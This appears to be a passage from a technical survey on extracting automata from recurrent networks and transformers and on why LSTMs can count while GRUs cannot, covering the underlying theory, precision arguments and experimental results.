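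Mayr and Yovine's random sampling at least bounds the remaining risk. If a hypothesis disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of strings, the chance that m random strings all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm). According to Muškardin, the r-th equivalence query uses m = (ln(1/δ) + r ln 2)/ε strings, which keeps this chance below δ/2ʳ, so the chances over all queries add up to at most δ. With ε and δ both at 1%, the first query needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154. Even so, Muškardin found that conformance testing quickly refuted some automata that had passed the random sampling.

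Weiss and colleagues answer Mayr and Yovine with the experiment on balanced parentheses, where random sampling fails. This does not answer the case for conformance testing, which does not rely on chance. For parentheses, however, Muškardin limited the tests by capping how often the grammar's recursive rules apply, which requires the tester to know the grammar. A user could also combine the two approaches by running conformance tests on any automaton that the abstraction accepts, just as the extended version already runs 100 random strings. Black-box testing also has a practical advantage because, as *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* points out, methods that look inside a network are useless when its owner keeps the weights secret.

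### Weighted automata and grammars

A DFA only accepts or rejects a sequence, so it can't represent the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next symbol. In 2019 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to extract deterministic weighted automata, whose transitions carry such probabilities. A network rarely gives exactly the same probability twice, so their method treats two rows of L*'s table as equal if they agree within a tolerance. Takamasa Okudono and colleagues (2020) instead built a weighted automaton algebraically, then refined it with a version of the 2018 equivalence query.

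In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Yellin and Gail Weiss start from the pattern seen with parentheses, where each DFA that L* proposes handles one more level of nesting than the last. They treat these DFAs as increasingly accurate approximations of a context-free language, identify what each step adds, and turn the repeated addition into a recursive grammar rule. The grammar deliberately generalizes beyond the network, which they expect to handle only a limited depth, so it is better evidence of the rule behind the training data than of how the network handles very deep strings.

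### Transformers

Transformers, which have largely replaced RNNs in language processing, compute each output from all the earlier symbols instead of updating a state after each symbol. Two papers from 2024 disagree on how to extract automata from them. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), Zhang and colleagues regard transformers as stateless, train an RNN to imitate the transformer, and apply the 2018 method to the RNN. They describe the resulting state transitions as a "simulation" and not a true picture of how transformers process formal languages.

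Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, call the intermediate RNN redundant. They treat the transformer's last vector before the output layer as its state. A transformer that recognises a regular language must distinguish the automaton's states in this vector, even though it computes the vector from the whole string each time. Their approach seems preferable, since an RNN that imitates the transformer adds its own errors and its states are not the transformer's. They extract Moore machines, which are DFAs with any number of output labels instead of just "accept" and "reject".

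Their one-layer transformers were trained on strings of length 32. For six simple languages, extraction recovered the exact target in 17 of 18 runs. But the transformers failed to learn Parity, the strings with an odd number of 1s, beyond the length they were trained on. Extraction finished in under a quarter of a second in two of the three Parity runs, yet on average the extracted machines predicted the transformers' output at the end of long strings no better than chance. The search evidently covered only short strings, so the early-stopping problem also occurs with transformers.

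Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to check a popular measure of success, which counts a valid string as correct if the model predicts every symbol in it as a possible continuation. They found that a transformer can get a perfect score on this measure even though it has learned the wrong language.

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's layers. People write RASP programs to work out how a transformer could solve a task, whereas extracted automata describe how a particular trained network behaves.

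Recent work still concerns small models. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud keep L* but divide the state space with hyperplanes, and they also study RNNs trained on regular languages. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, aim to verify large language models, but their reduction covers a single-layer transformer. They rewrite its attention mechanism as an RNN that keeps running sums. These sums depend on the last symbol of the string, so an RNN reading from left to right would need a separate set of sums for each possible last symbol.

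They then approximate the RNN with a weighted automaton, using a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix up to a chosen length. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, indicates how many states the automaton needs. With two symbols and strings of up to length 5, the table has 63 rows and 63 columns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, typical of a language model, strings of up to length 2 require about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

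### What an extracted automaton explains

L* builds the extracted DFA entirely from how the network classifies strings, and uses the state vectors only to help find counterexamples. The ICML paper's description of the DFA as capturing the network's "state dynamics" is therefore too strong. Suppose one network tracks whether the number of a's is even by switching a single number between 1 and −1, while another counts the a's and its classifier checks whether the total is even. Both networks accept the same strings, so a correct extraction returns the same two-state automaton for both, even though they compute the answer differently.

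The regions of the abstraction reveal more about the inside of the network. When an extraction succeeds, they line up with the automaton's states and show where in the state space the network encodes the necessary distinctions. Adriaensen and Maene consider this alignment a key strength of the method, but the alignment is unreliable when the extraction does not finish. On the 40 poorly trained networks, automata built from the regions agreed with the networks on only 61 to 70% of strings. Even a perfect alignment would not explain how the weights move the network from one region to the next.

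For some purposes, a description of behaviour is enough. Marzouk distinguishes between extracting an automaton to understand how a network represents a language and extracting one to replace the network with something faster and more transparent. A replacement only has to give the same answers as the network. Behaviour is also enough for verification, in which an engineer checks that a network never accepts a forbidden kind of string. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, learn a DFA from the network and check the property on the DFA. If the DFA violates the property, repeating a loop in it can turn one faulty string into a family of longer ones. The engineer still has to run each string through the network, because the DFA may misclassify it.

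## Why an LSTM can count and a GRU cannot

Extraction from an LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ produced ever larger automata, but these were not enough to tell whether the network counted or had learned each length separately. The update equations help answer that question because they determine what values a state can take and how one symbol can change them.

### The two update rules

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) has two vectors, a cell state c and an output h. For each symbol it computes three gates, f, i and o, and a candidate value c̃. All four depend on the current symbol and the previous h. Gates lie between 0 and 1, because they come from a sigmoid function, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1, because it comes from a tanh. The update is:

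cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Each dimension has its own gates. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate comes in, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the classifier and the next update receive. Because f and i are separate, a cell can keep its whole value and still add to it. Weiss and colleagues obtain all four counter operations this way:

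| Operation | f | i | c̃ | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

All these settings lie at the ends of their ranges, so large weights are enough to reach them and small errors in the weights hardly matter. The classifier receives the tanh of the counter, which is 0 at 0, about 0.76 at 1, and rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic from about 10 upwards. Like a counter machine, the classifier can therefore distinguish zero from nonzero but not 10 from 11.

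A GRU (gated recurrent unit) has a single vector h and updates it like this:

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ

In a GRU, a single gate, z, controls both how much of the old state to keep and how much of the candidate h̃ to add. A second gate, r, scales the old state inside the candidate's formula. As in an LSTM, the candidate comes from a tanh, so its values lie between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, so it stays in that range too.

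The size of each step also depends on the current state, since the change is (1 − z)(h̃ − h). Suppose z is 0.99 and the candidate h̃ is 1 for every a and −1 for every b. The first a raises the state by 0.01, but the hundredth raises it by only 0.0037, to 0.63. The first b then lowers it by 0.016, and the state returns to zero after about 49 b's instead of 100. A GRU can partly correct for this by adjusting its gates and candidate, but doing so requires precise intermediate values. Weiss and colleagues argue that such solutions are much harder to find and keep stable. They add that an LSTM loses its single-cell counter if its gates are tied in the same way, with i = 1 − f.

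### The argument and its premises

The ACL paper also covers two simpler networks. The tanh-RNN computes hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where W and U are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants. The ReLU-RNN uses ReLU units instead of tanh. The argument has four premises:

1. The network reads each symbol once and stops computing when the input ends.
2. It stores numbers with finite precision.
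3. GRU and tanh-RNN states stay between −1 and 1.
4. LSTM cells and ReLU units can grow without limit.

The first two exclude the constructions behind Turing completeness. Weiss and colleagues conclude from the second and third that a GRU or tanh-RNN has no unit that can count without bound, so it recognises only regular languages. They conclude from the fourth that LSTMs and ReLU-RNNs are at least as powerful as the paper's simplified counter machines. A ReLU unit cannot go below zero, so the ReLU-RNN counts increments in one unit and decrements in another, and the classifier compares the two. ReLU-RNNs are hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

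### Counting in binary

The argument so far covers only single units. Weiss and colleagues prove that a tanh-RNN cannot combine several bounded units into a binary counter if the counter has at least three digits and must go both up and down. Each unit in such a counter would hold one digit, with a positive value standing for 1 and a negative value for 0, so thirty units would be enough to count to a billion.

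The proof compares the effects of the symbols "up" and "down" on the same state h. Before applying the tanh, the network computes Uh + b_up for "up" and Uh + b_down for "down", where each b includes the symbol's own contribution. The tanh preserves signs, so the signs of its outputs depend only on these sums. The difference between the sums, b_up − b_down, does not depend on h.

- From 1 (001), up must give 2 (010) and down must give 0 (000). The middle digit is positive after up and negative after down, so the middle entry of b_up − b_down must be positive.
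- From 3 (011), up must give 4 (100) and down must give 2 (010). Now the middle digit is negative after up and positive after down, so the same entry must be negative.

No number can meet both conditions, so the counter cannot exist. Adding units does not make this encoding work, because their contributions cancel too. The proof rules out this encoding, but a tanh-RNN with more units can still count to 7 by imitating an eight-state DFA.

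The proof does not cover the GRU, because its gates make the old state's contribution to the update depend on the symbol, so the terms in h no longer cancel. A GRU can hold a binary counter that only counts up. On each a, a digit must flip if and only if all the lower digits are 1. The gate z can test this because it is a threshold on the sum of the lower digits, and a candidate of tanh(−Nh), with N large, supplies the opposite digit. Every gate is saturated. With 24 units counting a's, 24 counting b's, one checking the order and a classifier that compares the two counts, a GRU could recognise aⁿbⁿ up to n = 16,777,215.

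That number is still a bound, so the GRU remains a finite automaton. But the bound far exceeds the length of any string in these experiments, so the practical difference between the architectures must come from what the networks learn in training, as Weiss and colleagues also point out. A network trained on short strings never uses the higher digits, so training doesn't teach it to carry into them. An LSTM, by contrast, adds 1 by the same rule at 5 and at 5,000.

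### What "finite precision" has to mean

Taken literally, the second premise makes every network finite-state. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) note that m units with k bits each have 2ᵐᵏ possible states, and they prove that finite-precision ReLU-RNNs and GRUs are exactly as powerful as DFAs. Weiss and colleagues had ranked the ReLU-RNN above the GRU, but this result makes the two equal. The same count applies to an LSTM, so it is finite-state too.

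An LSTM counter that adds 1 at a time in 32-bit floating point would stop at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore rounds back to 2²⁴. Weiss and colleagues do not calculate this limit.

A GRU unit has enough distinct values to count with, but it lacks an update that moves through them in equal steps. About 2.1 billion different 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1. They are denser near zero, but even a counter with equal steps of 2⁻²⁴ could take 2²⁴ steps from 0 to 1, as many as the LSTM. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) use a more cautious step size and still arrive at about 1.5 million distinguishable steps between −0.9 and 0.9.

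Defining precision differently is one way to make the theorem hold. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) attributes to the ACL paper a definition in which numbers have unlimited bits before the binary point but only p bits after it. An LSTM cell can then hold any whole number, while the range between −1 and 1 contains only 2ᵖ⁺¹ − 1 values. The conclusion follows, but largely because this definition lets a network store unlimited information in large numbers but not in small ones.

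### Saturated networks

William Merrill proposed a better repair in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), and *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020), by Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, built on it. They multiply all of a network's parameters by a number N and let N grow without limit. A gate with input 0.5 has the value 0.62 at N = 1 and 0.993 at N = 10, and approaches 1 as N grows. In the limit, every gate is 0 or 1 and every candidate is −1 or 1. They call the result a saturated network.

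They then ask how many states the network can reach on strings of up to n symbols, and measure memory as the number of bits needed to tell these states apart. In a saturated LSTM, each cell holds a whole number between −n and n, so k cells have at most (2n + 1)ᵏ combinations of values, and the memory grows as log n. In a saturated GRU that starts at zero, each unit either keeps its value or becomes −1 or 1. Ten units can reach at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, however long the string is, so the memory is constant.

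This separates the two architectures without relying on the number format. It also limits what the LSTM can do, since memory of log n is too little to recognise palindromes, for example. However, the theorems describe idealised networks, and Merrill and colleagues only conjecture that they extend to ordinary ones.

The hierarchy of Merrill and colleagues also distinguishes between ways of counting. The QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM, computes its gates from the last few symbols, not from its own state. It can count, but its count cannot affect later updates. An LSTM can recognize aⁿbⁿ followed by any string of a's and b's, because it can detect that its counter has returned to zero and record this in another cell. They prove that a single-layer QRNN cannot recognize this language with any classifier.

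They tested these predictions on networks trained with strings of length 64, but the first experiments mistakenly used a QRNN whose input gate was tied to 1 minus its forget gate. An appendix reports corrected runs. On the task of accepting strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5, the LSTM and all the QRNN variants now reached 100% accuracy at length 64. The single-layer QRNN with a linear classifier declined soonest on longer strings, as the theory predicts. On aⁿbⁿ plus a suffix, the single-layer QRNN did worse than the LSTM with either a simple or a stronger classifier.

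With its gates mistakenly tied, the single-layer QRNN did not reach 100% even at length 64, which fits the claim that tying the gates removes the counter. But none of these experiments included a GRU, so they do not directly test the contrast in the ACL paper.

According to the appendix, only longer strings are a fair test because random strings of length 64 rarely contain many more of one letter than the other. The appendix's figure is a difference of at most 8 in 95% of these strings. The correct figure is about 16, since 8 is one standard deviation, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

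### The 2018 experiment

Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in 2001 that LSTMs can learn aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. They analysed the cells and found that the networks counted up and down, as summarised in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018). Weiss and colleagues added the comparison with the GRU. They trained single-layer networks with 10 dimensions, using n up to 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, until each network classified a held-out set perfectly.

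| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ: errors begin | after n = 256 | at n = 39 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: errors begin | after n = 100 | by n = 9 |
| aⁿbⁿ: test accuracy | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: test accuracy | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The GRU's first errors were accepting invalid strings, such as a³⁹b⁴⁰ and a⁹b¹⁰c¹². It still accepted aⁿbⁿ up to n = 198. Each test set had 1,000 strings, with n up to 200 or 150 and each block lengthened or shortened by up to 2. If these changes were evenly distributed, only about 4% of the aⁿbⁿcⁿ test strings were valid. A classifier that rejected everything would score 96%, well above the GRU and not far below the LSTM. The lengths at which errors begin are therefore more informative than the accuracies. The paper gives only one result per architecture and language, so we can't tell how much results vary between training runs.

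The LSTM's errors come from gates that are nearly but not fully saturated. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, which leaves 0.01n after aⁿbⁿ. If the classifier can handle an error of up to half a count, this network fails at about n = 50. To work up to n = 256 with the same tolerance, a network must have a mismatch of only about 0.002 per pair. Because the leftover in the example is positive, one more b brings the counter closer to zero. This matches the LSTM's behavior beyond n = 256, where it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹.

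An imperfect forget gate causes a different error. If f is 0.999 and each a adds exactly 1, the cell holds 95.2 after 100 a's. Its value keeps decaying while the b's arrive and reaches zero after about 91 of them.

### Longer strings and harder tests

Later experiments confirm that LSTMs count accurately on longer strings than GRUs do, but do not show that LSTMs learn to count exactly. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained single-unit networks on balanced brackets of up to 50 symbols. Ten LSTMs averaged 100% on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, against 92.5% for ten GRUs. On 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, no LSTM or GRU processed any without error. The first error came on average at position 917 for the LSTMs and 473 for the GRUs. The only network to get any of these strings right was a ReLU-RNN, with 4%, although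 ReLU-RNNs did worst on the shorter strings.

They also tested 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, which is what a leaking forget gate would cause. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because their downward steps were larger when the count was high. El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated activations in only a few of the LSTMs.

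This is a problem for the saturated theory as a description of trained networks. In its favour, Merrill (2021) argues in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* that weights tend to keep growing during training, which pushes networks towards saturation. He also cites LSTM language models whose gates cluster near fixed values. But a tendency towards saturation is not enough for exact counting, since small errors add up.

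Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that the usual training objectives are at fault. They followed the recipe of Weiss and colleagues to build an LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand, with three cells and weights of 127 to saturate the gates. It was correct on every string up to n = 1,500, and they argue that it is for any n, although in 32-bit arithmetic its counter would stop increasing at 2²⁴. They then trained LSTMs of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings. The one with the best validation loss was trained on strings with n up to 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

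On the training data, the exact network and this trained one had almost the same prediction loss, 0.358. Another trained network, which generalised worse, had a slightly lower loss, 0.357. Standard penalties on large weights count against the exact network, because saturation needs large weights. With one such penalty, the lowest loss near the exact network was 250, compared with 17 near the trained one. An objective based on the number of bits needed to describe the network and the data favoured the exact network, but gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. Lan and colleagues examined only the regions around a few networks, so they have not shown that ordinary training can never find an exact counter.

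Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test strings. Dave and colleagues trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Mean accuracy was 99.3% when the invalid strings were random, but 74.4% when they were near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ. LSTMs with random, untrained recurrent weights and a trained classifier scored 93.1% and 74.5%, so training the recurrent weights did not improve mean accuracy on near misses. The invalid strings in the 2018 test set were all near misses, so easy random strings did not inflate its results.

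A similar dispute concerns a network prepared for rapid language learning. Its developers scored it on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, which for aⁿbⁿ are mostly short. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) reports that a broader test, including a direct measure of counting, showed a substantial gap between this network and a Bayesian model that had learned the correct rule.

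### Newer recurrent models

Interest in recurrence has revived because transformers need a lot of computation on long inputs. State-space models such as Mamba update each dimension by hₜ = A(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ). With A = 1 and B = ±1, this is a counter, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that such models can recognise counter languages. As in the QRNN, a single layer's gates depend on the input and not on the count.

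Sarrof and colleagues also prove that Mamba cannot recognise whether a string has an even number of 1s for strings of every length, because its gate A is never negative. A two-state DFA can do this, and so can a GRU. An architecture can therefore be capable of counting but not of finite-state computation, or the reverse.

The xLSTM, which Beck and colleagues introduced in *xLSTM* (2024), is designed to have both. It extends the LSTM with exponential gates and a matrix memory, and some of its layers feed their state back into their gates. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design. All three were trained on synthetic counting tasks and tested on longer strings, and the xLSTM kept counting well beyond its training length. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company with a stake in the xLSTM,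 so independent replication would be valuable.

Hartl and colleagues suggest that better counting and state tracking explain why the xLSTM also did best at writing code, where it led by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points on one benchmark. The link is plausible, since code is full of nested brackets, but the models differ in other ways. Weiss and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2018, noting that researchers who processed bracketed parse trees reported using LSTMs and not GRUs.

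### What a located counter explains

Weiss and colleagues plotted all ten cells of their LSTMs while the networks read a string. On a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰c¹⁰⁰, two cells rose and fell like the counters in the two-counter machine for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The GRU plots showed no such pattern. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes an LSTM with eight units that had learned to track six kinds of freely interleaved brackets. Six of its units moved in even steps, like separate counters.

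An automaton for aⁿbⁿ up to n = 20 needs a separate state for each number of a's, and nothing in it connects these states. The LSTM's counter cell shows what extraction did not, that the states are successive values of a single variable, with one rule for a and one for b. The cell also explains errors on strings far outside the training data, such as when the leftover value made the LSTM accept one b too many. An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, so a single cell is a natural place for the count.

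Still, a plot shows only that a cell's value follows the count, not that the network uses it. Some of the LSTMs in the 2019 study had units that counted the length of the input, which is not enough to determine whether the brackets balance. In the best trained network of Lan and colleagues, one cell held an imperfect count, and the role of the other two was unclear. A stronger test would be to add 1 to the cell halfway through aⁿbⁿ and check whether the network then requires one more b.

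The absence of a pattern is harder to interpret, because the GRU with a binary counter described above would count correctly without any single unit rising and falling with the count. Most of its units would switch between −1 and 1 at long intervals. The best evidence that the trained GRUs had not learned to count is therefore that they accepted strings such as a³⁹b⁴⁰, which are well within the lengths they were trained on.
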